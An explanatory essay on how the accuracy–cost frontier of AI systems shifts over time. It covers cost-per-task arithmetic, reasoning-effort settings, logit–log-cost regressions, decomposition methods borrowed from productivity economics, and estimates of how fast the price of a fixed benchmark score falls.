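# Measuring how the AI accuracy–cost frontier shifts over time

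## The accuracy–cost frontier and the ways it can move

The AI accuracy–cost frontier is the curve of the best test score that any available system reaches at each level of spending on a given date. Most current AI systems can score higher when users pay for more computation, so a score means little without its cost. The curve moves over time in two ways. Systems reach scores that no earlier system had reached at any tested price, and scores already reached become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that from April 2024 to November 2025 the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The main reason to measure these movements separately is that forecasts of when businesses will use AI and forecasts of when AI will become dangerous depend on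 them to different degrees.

### What a score is and what it costs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, built one from Chilean teachers' exams, with 920 multiple-choice questions of four options each. They ran 97 language models (systems that read and write text) on it, and the scores ranged from 28% to 89%. Blind guessing earns about 25%, so the weakest model did barely better than chance. While building the test, they noticed that most models kept missing about one question in ten. They found ambiguous wording and questions with more than one right answer, and removed those questions. On a benchmark that hasn't been cleaned this way, even a perfect system would score below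 100%.

Developers mostly sell access to their models by the token, a fragment of a word, with one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra, then the company's strongest public model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. Suppose a question takes 2,000 tokens to pose and a model writes 10,000 tokens in response. Then:

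- Astra costs 2,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 10,000 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.02 + $0.50 = $0.52.
- Luna costs $0.0004 + $0.012, or about 1.2 cents.

Luna is 42 times cheaper per task if both models write the same amount, which they seldom do. *Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, computes cost per task in the same way, but with a separate price for input the provider has stored from an earlier request. It notes that a model that writes more will cost more per task even at identical token prices. Cost per task can therefore rise while token prices fall, if models write enough additional text.

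Many of the tokens users pay for are intermediate work that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI hides this text but charges for it as output, and says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users can roughly control the amount with a setting called reasoning effort, which on OpenAI's models can range from "none" to "max". One model at one token price can therefore have several scores, each with a different cost. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page and refer to the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

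| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |

The cost per task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max. The step from low to medium added nine points and 8 million tokens, while the last step added two points and 22 million tokens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which charts scores on a series of puzzle benchmarks against cost per task, joins each model's results with a line and describes this flattening as typical. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that some models have four effort levels and most have one, so a ranking of models at their best settings reflects both ability and the amount of work each vendor allows.

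A higher effort setting does not always cost more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at max effort, for $26,098 over the whole test, and 38.6% at medium effort, for $48,090 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote fewer tokens at low effort than at medium effort, but it kept repeating actions that did not work and needed an average of 56 steps instead of 32.5, with each step requiring a paid call to the model.

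The software around a model also affects its accuracy and cost. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, its score at high effort rose from 54.8% to 99.9%, and the cost fell from $40,705 to $18,817. Each point on the chart therefore represents the combination of a model, a setting and the software that runs the model.

### The frontier as two functions

Each system *i* available on date *t* has a score *aᵢ* and a cost per task *cᵢ*. From these data we can find the highest score available within a given budget and the lowest cost of reaching a given score.

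- **Accuracy at fixed cost:** A(c, t) = the highest *aᵢ* among systems with *cᵢ* ≤ c.
- **Cost at fixed accuracy:** C(a, t) = the lowest *cᵢ* among systems with *aᵢ* ≥ a.

The two functions are inverses in the sense that C(a, t) ≤ c exactly when A(c, t) ≥ a, meaning that a score can be reached within a budget if and only if the best score at that budget is at least as high. Because only finitely many systems exist, the curve is a staircase, flat until the budget covers the cost of the next better system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, draws the curve this way. Lelièvre and colleagues instead join the outermost points with straight lines, which gives a slightly different cost for any score between those of two tested systems.

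Trend charts usually fix one argument and vary the date. Gundlach and colleagues cap the budget and plot A, the best score under that cap, over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page fixes capability thresholds and plots C, the cost of reaching them, over time.

A dominated model is one that another model beats on score at no greater cost, or on cost at no lower score. It lies off the frontier, and a buyer who cares only about these two quantities has no reason to choose it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at max effort tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index, at $3.26 per task against $7.63. Fable 5.1 was dominated. All of Astra's effort levels, down to $0.82, lay on the frontier. (These figures come from an earlier version of the index than the table above, and points from two versions do not belong on one chart.)

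A model's effort setting, like a model itself, can be dominated on one benchmark but not on another. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and it scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, with medium costing about twice as much. On the harder OSWorld2, it scored 35.3% at low effort and 59.9% at medium. Each benchmark has its own frontier, and a buyer whose tasks differ from both benchmarks faces another, which perhaps nobody has measured.

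The ceiling is the highest score any system has reached by a given date at any cost tested. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with far more computation. A was therefore 75.7% at the contest's limit, while the ceiling was 87.5%. From then on, ARC Prize required reported results to include cost. Ties at the ceiling are another reason to report it. In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, four models shared the top score of 98%, but the cost of a full run ranged from about nine cents to over $1.50, so only the cheapest of the four can be on the frontier.

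Under these definitions, the frontier can move without a new model. A provider that cuts its token price lowers C overnight, so Gundlach and colleagues count each price change as a new data point. C can also rise if the cheapest host of an old model stops offering it. They found such cases and excluded them, reasoning that a discontinued offer doesn't reflect technical progress.

### Three movements in an invented example

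Take an imaginary benchmark and the systems on its frontier in two successive years.

| Cost per question | Score in year 0 | Score in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 40% | 60% |
| $0.10 | 60% | 70% |
| $1 | 70% | 80% |
| $10 | not tested | 85% |

**The same score can cost less over time.** A score of 60% cost $0.10 in year 0 and $0.01 in year 1. The cost of a 70% score fell from $1 to $0.10 over the same year. In both cases, C fell by a factor of 10 in one year.

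**The same money bought a higher score.** The best score rose from 40% to 60% at one cent, from 60% to 70% at ten cents, and from 70% to 80% at a dollar.

**A new score at a new level of spending.** The ceiling rose from 70% to 85%, and the record cost (the cost per question at which a system first reached the ceiling) rose from $1 to $10. A journalist comparing the best model of each year would report that AI had improved and become ten times as expensive, while a firm satisfied with 70% would find that its bill had fallen by 90%.

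The 80% system beats the old ceiling but costs no more than the old record did, so a higher ceiling does not by itself imply a higher cost. We cannot calculate an annual factor for it, because no system available in year 0 reached that score and C(80%, year 0) therefore has no value. It is unknown whether some year-0 system would have exceeded 70% with $10 to spend on each question. The next step of the analysis, splitting progress into a higher ceiling and a lower cost, depends partly on the answer. At the bottom of the table, the lowest cost of reaching 40% is $0.01 in both years, which looks like no progress only because the table includes no system that costs less than a cent.

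Real frontiers have moved in a similar way. On the teachers' exam, Lelièvre and colleagues found that the best score at $0.10 per million tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% that November and 82% in June 2025. In April 2024, the best score at any price was 76%, at $15 per million. These prices cover only input tokens. That is reasonable for models that answer with a single letter, as instructed, but it leaves out the hidden output of reasoning models and so makes them look cheaper than they are.

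### Converting between rates

Published studies express the fall in cost as a yearly multiple, a slope in logarithms, a percentage per quarter or a halving time. All of these follow from the annual factor F, which is last year's cost of a score divided by this year's:

- log rate per year = ln F
- fall over a year = 1 − 1/F
- fall over a quarter: q = 1 − F^(−1/4), so that F = 1/(1 − q)⁴
- halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F ≈ 8.32 / ln F

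If the cost falls 47% a quarter, 0.53 of it remains after three months and 0.53⁴ = 0.079 after twelve. The cost therefore falls by a factor of 1/0.079, or about 13, each year. The natural log of that factor is 2.54, so the cost halves every (12 ln 2)/2.54 = 3.3 months.

| Annual factor | Log rate | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 16% | 12 months |
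| 5 | 1.61 | 80% | 33% | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 44% | 3.6 months |
| 13 | 2.54 | 92% | 47% | 3.3 months |
| 100 | 4.61 | 99% | 68% | 1.8 months |
| 900 | 6.80 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 months |

Yearly percentages hide large differences when they are close to 100%. A 99% fall leaves a price one-tenth as high as a 90% fall does. Log rates are the easiest to work with when a fall has several causes, because factors multiply and their logs add. If better hardware halves the cost and better software divides it by 5, the cost falls by a factor of 2 × 5 = 10, or 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30 in natural logs. An annual factor can also be based on less than a year of change. A price that halves in one month has an annualised factor of 2¹², or 4,096, but that is no reason to expect it to keep halving in each of the other eleven months.

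### Log costs and logit scores

Charts of the frontier nearly always put cost on a logarithmic scale because prices vary too widely for an ordinary one. The systems in *ActuBench* span six orders of magnitude in cost, and costs within the leading group alone in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* differ by a factor of more than 1,200. On an ordinary axis running to $10, the one-cent and ten-cent systems of the invented example would both sit in the first hundredth of its length. On a log axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a tenfold price cut moves any system the same distance to the left. Free systems can't be plotted on a log axis, because zero has no logarithm. Gundlach and colleagues dropped models listed at $0, which they took for promotional offers. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) avoids prices and plots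 the number of arithmetic operations per query, also on a log scale. This measure excludes the vendor's margin and everything else besides computation that affects what a customer pays.

Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Near the top, a percentage point is hard to gain, and a straight upward trend line would eventually run past 100%. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the log of the odds of a right answer and has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80% and 3.89 at 98%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, about as much as going from 50% to 67%. In the invented example, the score rises ten points at both prices, but the logit rises 0.44 at ten cents and 0.54 at a dollar.

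Gundlach and colleagues give a further reason for the choice. Earlier work had found that scores rise with the log of the computation spent on answering, except near the extremes, and follow an S-shaped logistic curve in the computation spent on training. From these related results, they infer that the logit of the score should be roughly linear in log cost, which is convenient because a simple regression needs that form.

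The transformation also magnifies noise near 100%, where tests are worst at separating systems. *ActuBench* has 100 multiple-choice questions, so a single question separates 98% from 99%. A score of 100% has an infinite logit, and GPT-6.2 has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On the older ARC-AGI-1, ten releases between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. Near a limit like that, scores give almost no information about which system is better, and the frontier can move only through changes in cost.

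## Separating a higher ceiling from a lower cost

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of progress is to assume that the best available score depends only on spending and the date, through one equation:

logit(a) = α + β ln c + γt

Here *a* is the best score available for *c* dollars per task, and *t* is time in years. The constant α sets the starting level, β is the gain in the logit per unit of ln c, and γ is the gain in the logit per year at constant spending. On a chart of logit score against log cost, this frontier is a straight line that moves up by the same distance every year and keeps its slope. Real frontiers only approximate this. However, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* plots mathematics and programming scores against the log of the resources used, and its S-curves have the general shape that the equation implies.

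### Three rates from one equation

If spending stays constant, so does β ln c, and the logit of the score rises by γ a year, which is the rate of improvement in accuracy at fixed cost.

If the score stays constant instead, we can solve the equation for cost:

ln C(a, t) = (logit(a) − α − γt) / β

At a fixed score, only γt changes with time, so ln C falls by γ/β a year and cost falls by a factor of e^(γ/β). Because β is in the denominator, for a given γ the cost of reaching a fixed score falls fastest on benchmarks where extra spending adds little accuracy. If gaining a few points takes a hundred times the budget, a technical advance that adds the same few points cuts the cost of reaching a given score by 99%.

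For the record score, suppose that the log of the record cost grows by s a year, so that ln c = ln c₀ + st. Substituting this into the equation gives:

logit(record) = α + β ln c₀ + (γ + βs)t

The record therefore improves by γ + βs a year, where γ comes from better technology and βs from bigger budgets. With β = 0.2, γ = 0.46 and s = 2.30, the rates are as follows.

| Quantity | Rate per year | With these numbers |
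|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at fixed cost | γ | logit rises 0.46 |
| Cost at fixed accuracy | −γ/β | falls by a factor of 10 |
| Record score | γ + βs | logit rises 0.92 |
| Record cost | s | rises by a factor of 10 |

If the record score is 70% and costs $1, then after a year of progress at these rates, 70% costs $0.10, 79% costs $1, and the new record of 85% costs $10. The cost of a 70% score can fall tenfold while the cost of the record rises tenfold because the record is now a higher score. After another year, 85% costs $1 and the next record costs $100.

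If the ceiling's logit rises by g a year, record costs grow at the rate s = (g − γ)/β, so they increase exactly when the ceiling rises faster than accuracy at fixed cost. Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate β and γ by regression, give an example in which the price of computation falls by a factor of 10 but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, so the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

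The cost of reaching a given score can fall very quickly. In June 2025, Lelièvre and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, nearly matched the best score of April 2024 on the Chilean teachers' exam. It cost 3.5 cents per million input tokens, less than 1/400 of the price of the model that had achieved that score.

### Why the order of the steps matters

In the invented example, the record rose from 70% at $1 to 85% at $10, a gain of 15 points. The obvious way to split this gain is to hold the budget at $1 first. The best score at that budget rose from 70% to 80%, so the frontier shift contributed 10 points. Raising the budget to $10 then added the other 5.

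An analyst could just as well raise the budget first. Nobody tested a year-0 system at $10, but suppose one would have scored 72%. The larger budget would then contribute 2 points, and the frontier shift at $10, from 72% to 85%, would contribute 13.

| Order | Frontier shift | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shift first | 10 points | 5 points |
| Budget first | 13 points | 2 points |
| Average of both | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |

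The three points that change columns arise only when the new technology and the larger budget are combined. Spending ten times as much adds 5 points with the new systems but 2 with the old ones. Averaging splits the three disputed points equally between the two causes, but this is a convention, and it still relies on the 72%, which is a guess.

Economists face the same problem when they explain why countries grow. Kumar and Russell (2002), in *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening*, split the growth in output per worker in 57 countries from 1965 to 1990 into shifts of the world production frontier (the most that any country could produce with given inputs), each country's movement towards that frontier, and movement along it as capital per worker increased. Capital per worker corresponds to spending per task here. The frontier shift can differ at a country's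 old and new levels of capital. Kumar and Russell call the choice between the two arbitrary, so they report an average, which is geometric because their components multiply. In the invented example, the same average attributes a 16% rise in the score to the frontier shift and 4.5% to the budget, which multiply to the total rise of 21%. Kumar and Russell also measured the shift at each level of capital separately. The results differed significantly for many countries, but the overall distribution hardly changed.

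The order doesn't matter if technology improves output by the same proportion at every level of capital, a condition economists call Hicks neutrality. The logit equation has a similar property because γ is the same at every budget, so both orders give the same split in logits. But the split in percentage points still depends on the order. With the numbers used above, a year of technical progress and a tenfold increase in budget each add 0.46 logits, but whichever is counted first raises the score from 70% to 79%, and the other raises it from 79% to 85%.

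Real splits can depend much more heavily on the order. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained in long reasoning, with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a trend line through the newer model's scores at different reasoning lengths and used it to estimate what that model would score with as few tokens as the older one used. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain at the old token budget, and the rest of the gain comes from writing more tokens.

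| Benchmark | Gain at the old budget | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This calculation counts the shift first. Counting the tokens first would mean giving the older model up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH, which it wasn't trained to use. If it had gained nothing from them, the new training would account for all 34 points instead of 6, and the average of the two orders would be 20 points for training and 14 for tokens. The older model would probably have gained something, since users can, for example, ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. However, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) found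 that such methods rarely improved results enough to justify their cost. Ord's title is therefore true if the shift is counted first, but may be false if the tokens are. His practical point holds in either order, since anyone who wants the additional 28 points has to pay for the longer reasoning every time.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, had earlier examined the same two models and found a roughly even split. It measured progress by how much more training computation the older model would have needed to match the newer one, and separated the causes by comparing the newer model with its extended reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as training, while Ord counts it as spending.

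*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply to Ord from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also disputes what should count as higher spending. It argues that models often cost more because they are doing bigger jobs. Suppose an AI system costs $5 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and a later system costs $10 on a job for which a person would charge $200. Spending has doubled in dollars but is still 5% of the human price, so Redwood Research would attribute none of the gain to heavier spending. The reply's charts use made-up data, and it presents the claim that most progress in 2025 was of this kind as a suspicion. The objection matters most when the score measures task length. On a fixed set of questions, the human price is the same for every system, so dividing costs by it moves all the points on a log chart equally and leaves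 the split unchanged.

### Scores with no earlier price

In the invented example, no system scored 85% in year 0, so the new record's $10 price had no earlier price to fall from.

The logit equation will still produce a price. With β = 0.2, a year-0 system would have needed about $84 per question to score 85%, so the new price of $10 looks like a drop by a factor of 8. If the year-0 system would instead have scored 72% at $10, β was only about 0.04 in that range, and the same extrapolation gives a price of about $1.4 billion. Both figures assume that the line continues beyond the last tested system. If the old technology levels off at 75%, it cannot reach 85% at any price.

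Erol and colleagues set the price of a correct answer to infinity when no model can produce one. This sensibly marks the task as infeasible, but a fall from infinity to $10 can't be converted to a meaningful annual factor or averaged with other price changes. They also include a human expert as an alternative supplier, which keeps the lowest price finite. If an expert charges $20 for a problem and a new model solves it for $2, the price has fallen by a factor of 10. A model that solves it for $30 leaves the lowest price at $20, so its achievement doesn't show up. With the expert included, the method measures savings on human labour, and its results depend on wages as well as AI.

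Missing comparisons occur in economic data too. *Productivity Growth in Industrialized Countries* (Simar and Wilson, 1998) discusses earlier work in which the calculation of technical change had no solution for some countries. According to the paper, the data did not identify the figure for Ireland, and better computation would not fill this gap in the evidence.

A cost series for a new score therefore has to start when a system first reaches that score. The 85% score is first reached in year 1, at $10, so the annual factor by which its cost changes can be calculated from year 2. Until then, the score counts only as a rise in the ceiling.

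The comparison is easier in the other direction. A(c, t) is defined at any budget that can buy at least one system, because a buyer with $10 can still choose the $1 system. The best year-0 score at $10 is therefore 70%, and increasing the budget first contributes nothing.

### When the frontier moves unevenly

The equation has a single γ and a single β, so it implies that the price of reaching any score falls at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by grouping models by their scores on GPQA Diamond. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest. An average of those rates would badly mislead buyers who need the hardest questions answered, as well as those who need only the easiest.

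An additional term allows for some unevenness:

logit(a) = α + β ln c + γt + δt ln c

At a fixed budget, the logit rises by γ + δ ln c a year, so a positive δ means faster progress at higher budgets. The cost of a fixed score falls at a rate of (γ + δ ln c)/(β + δt), which depends on both the score and the date. In the invented example, the slope between $1 and $10 rises from 0.04 in year 0 to 0.15 in year 1, so δ is about 0.11. The two orders give different results in logits because the term δt ln c depends on both time and spending and can't be attributed to either alone.

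Kumar and Russell also found that the frontier moved unevenly. Between 1965 and 1990, potential output rose by about 30% at very high levels of capital per worker, hardly changed in the middle of the range, and appeared to fall at the lowest levels. They doubted that countries had lost technical knowledge and thought it more likely that their method had placed the frontier too low at that end, where few efficient countries defined it. AI benchmarks also have few data points in some ranges, especially at very high cost, where a single expensive test can determine that whole end of the curve.

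### Farrell's efficiency and the Malmquist index

So far the calculations have covered only systems on the frontier. Most systems lie off it, and economists have ways to measure how far. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) traces these measures to the British economist Michael Farrell, who in 1957 separated two reasons a business might cost more to run than it should. It may waste inputs, which is technical inefficiency, or it may use the wrong mix of inputs given their prices, which is allocative inefficiency. Cost efficiency is technical efficiency multiplied by allocative efficiency.

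Suppose a year-1 system scores 60% at $1 per question. A system on the frontier scores 60% for one cent, so the year-1 system's cost efficiency is 0.01/1, or 1%. Perhaps half of its tokens are unnecessary, for a technical efficiency of 50%, and the rest come from a large model where a small one would do, for an allocative efficiency of 2%. Measured by score instead, the system is much closer to the frontier, because $1 per question buys 80% there and the system achieves 60/80, or 75%, of that.

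The Malmquist index compares a producer's performance in two periods and separates movement of the frontier from the producer's catching up to it. For example, a company's ten-cent system might score 45% in year 0 and its replacement, at the same cost, 63% in year 1, while the best ten-cent score rises from 60% to 70%.

- **Catching up:** the company goes from 45/60 = 75% of the frontier score to 63/70 = 90%, a factor of 1.20.
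- **Frontier movement:** the best ten-cent score rises from 60% to 70%, a factor of 1.17.
- **Total:** 1.20 × 1.17 = 1.40, which equals 63/45.

If the company also changes its spending, the index needs a comparison with the frontier of each period:

M = √[ (D₀(1)/D₀(0)) × (D₁(1)/D₁(0)) ]

Dₛ(t) is the producer's output in period t divided by the most that the technology of period s could produce from the same inputs. The square root takes a geometric average over the two frontiers. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) applied the method to 17 countries from 1979 to 1988 and attributed all of US productivity growth to technical change and almost half of Japan's to greater efficiency. For AI, catching up could describe a company whose models are approaching the leading ones, but not a system that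 sets a record, because that system is already on the frontier.

The usual version of the index assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the input yields twice the output. Simar and Wilson show that without this assumption, when returns diminish, the formula can register a productivity gain for a producer whose output and input have grown in the same proportion, with no change in technology. Measuring every producer against the best ratio of output to input avoids that error but works poorly for test scores. In year 1 of the invented example, the one-cent system is the worst in the table but scores 6,000 percentage points per dollar, while the record-setting system scores 8.5 and so counts as about 700 times less efficient.

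Something similar happens in Du (2026). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* applies the method to token prices and quality scores, and of 318 models on sale in March 2026, it counts only two as fully efficient, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Du reports a frontier shift of 4.13 and almost no catching up from the first to the last quarter of 2024, then a frontier shift of 1.00, meaning no movement, over the following year. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that fixed scores got much cheaper over a period that includes most of 2025. Du's result means that the best ratio of quality to token price did not improve, and high scores can get much cheaper without improving that ratio. The assumption of constant returns is therefore not useful for AI, though Farrell's distinction between the frontier and the distance to it is.

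### The area under the frontier

Another way to summarise the frontier is to measure the area beneath it. With more than two quantities this becomes a volume, and researchers who compare optimisation methods call it the hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that if one set of results dominates another, its hypervolume is larger. For AI, the area must therefore increase if the new frontier is higher at some costs within the measured range and lower at none.

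In the invented example, costs range from one cent to $10 on a log scale, where each tenfold step has a width of 1. The area under the frontier is 40 + 60 + 70 = 170 in year 0 and 60 + 70 + 80 = 210 in year 1. Dividing by the total width of 3 gives average scores of 57% and 70%, a gain of about 13 points.

The new record of 85% adds nothing to this total because it begins at the $10 limit. Extending the range to $100 includes it, and the areas become 240 and 295. Some limit is necessary because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) notes, the hypervolume is undefined if one of the quantities is unbounded. *R2 v2* (2024) describes the difficulty of choosing a limit. A distant limit gives extra weight to the ends of the frontier, while a close one ignores systems beyond it. In an example from *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), one set of solutions scores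 11 to another's 19 under a close limit, but 96 to the other's 94 under a distant one.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the limit beyond the worst observed value by one-tenth of the observed range. Applying this rule to log costs in the invented example puts the limit at about $20. The rule prevents analysts from choosing a limit after seeing which result it favours, but a new, more expensive system would still move the limit, and analysts would then have to recalculate earlier years.

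Even with an agreed limit, the change in area doesn't show whether the ceiling rose or the cost fell. With the year 0 scores and the $10 limit, raising the one-cent score from 40% to 60% adds 20 to the area, and so does raising the one-dollar score from 70% to 90%. The one-cent improvement makes a 60% score ten times cheaper without changing the record score. The one-dollar improvement sets a new record, but earlier scores cost the same as before.

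## Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

The most direct way to measure the falling cost of AI is to choose a score and find the cheapest system that reached it at each date. This traces C(a, t) for a single score *a* and needs no assumption about the rest of the frontier. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, usually the score of some well-known model.
2. List every system that scored at least as high, with its release date and its price.
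3. At each date, keep the lowest price so far (the running minimum).
4. Fit a straight line, ln C = k − λt, to the logs of those prices. The annual factor is e^λ.

A running minimum can never rise, so the method assumes that the cheapest offer stays available. Analysts must also make several choices of their own, which explain much of the spread in published rates.

### Early estimates from token prices

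*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm a16z, applied the method to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It took old prices from the Internet Archive, averaged each model's input and output prices, and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only one of these models that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or a factor of 10 per year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of 62 in 20 months, or a factor of about 12 per year.

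Adamczewski (*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, 2025) extended the method to six benchmarks for Epoch AI and found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year. Epoch AI's data show rates almost as far apart on a single benchmark, the science test GPQA Diamond, when only the target score changes, although the title attributes the spread to differences between tasks. The endpoint column in the table below uses only the first and last price of each series.

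| Score to reach | First price | Last price | Months | Annual factor, endpoints | Annual factor, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (GPT-4) | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 | 27 | 40 |
| 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00 | $0.12 | 13 | 80 | 47 |
| 53% (GPT-4o) | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $6.00 | $0.18 | 8 | 260 | 250 |

The well-known estimate that prices fall by a factor of 900 a year comes from four prices over seven months. The last is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53%. Raising the target score by three points excludes Phi 4 and lowers the factor to 250. The slowest declines, by a factor of about 9 a year, are in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on MMLU and on the programming test HumanEval, measured over a year and a half. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

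### Why the line and the endpoints disagree

The top row of that table is a good example to work through because its two rates differ by half and its series has only six prices.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
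| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Between the first and last points, the price fell by a factor of 37.50/0.12 = 312 in 1.75 years. The natural log of 312 is 5.74, so the log rate is 3.28 a year, which is a factor of about 27 a year. The fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last, so it falls by a factor of more than 600 over the same period, which is a factor of about 40 a year.

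The prices in the middle cause the difference. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large lie well above the line, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash lie well below it. A steeper line passes closer to all four but introduces smaller errors at the two ends. The price fell unevenly, dropping 92% in one week, between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, and then only 8% in the last seven months of the series.

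The fit also depends on how often each price is counted. Epoch AI's line counts each record-setting model once. If we instead take the lowest price on the 14th of every month, we get 22 points, and the line through them falls by a factor of about 90 a year. Adding months without a new record makes the fall look faster because, when a price stays flat, drops sharply and stays flat again, the best-fitting line on a log scale is up to one and a half times as steep as the line joining the first and last points.

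The result also depends on the end date. If the lowest price was still 12 cents when Adamczewski published in March 2025, it had fallen by a factor of 312 in two years, or about 18 per year. The same six prices can therefore give an annual factor of 18, 27, 40 or 90. The endpoint figures at least describe what a buyer gained over a stated period. The fitted lines treat a steep drop that lasted about six months as a steady trend, and I would not extrapolate any of them.

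### From token prices to cost per task

Token prices are a fair guide to cost only when models write similar amounts. None of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table was a reasoning model, so the distortion there is probably modest. It became serious with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Appenzeller noted that in late 2024 o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. A chart of token prices would therefore show the two as equally expensive, even though o1 also produces long hidden reasoning.

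Ranking models by token price can even put them in the wrong order of actual cost. Across eight reasoning models and nine tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons, mainly because of differences in hidden reasoning.

Recent estimates therefore use cost per task. One 2025 estimate uses WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and revises it over five rounds. For each month, the analysis found the cheapest model that reached each score from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps. It then divided each score's cost series by its starting cost and fitted one line to all the series. The main result was that cost halves about every two months. The analysis checked this result against a shorter dataset from Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages.

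Both results depend heavily on the type of regression. An ordinary regression minimises errors in log cost, a reversed regression minimises errors in time, and a third type allows for errors in both.

| Regression | WeirdML halving time | Annual factor | Aider halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.37 months | 33 | 2.43 months | 31 |
| Errors in both | 1.99 months | 65 | 1.41 months | 365 |
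| Reversed | 1.67 months | 146 | 1.03 months | 3,200 |

The more the points scatter, the further apart these lines lie. Dividing the reversed halving time by the ordinary one gives the share of the variation in log cost that time accounts for, which is 70% for WeirdML and only 42% for Aider. Ordinary regression predicts cost from the date, which is what a forecaster needs. On both benchmarks, it shows cost falling by a factor of just over 30 a year, about half the headline rate.

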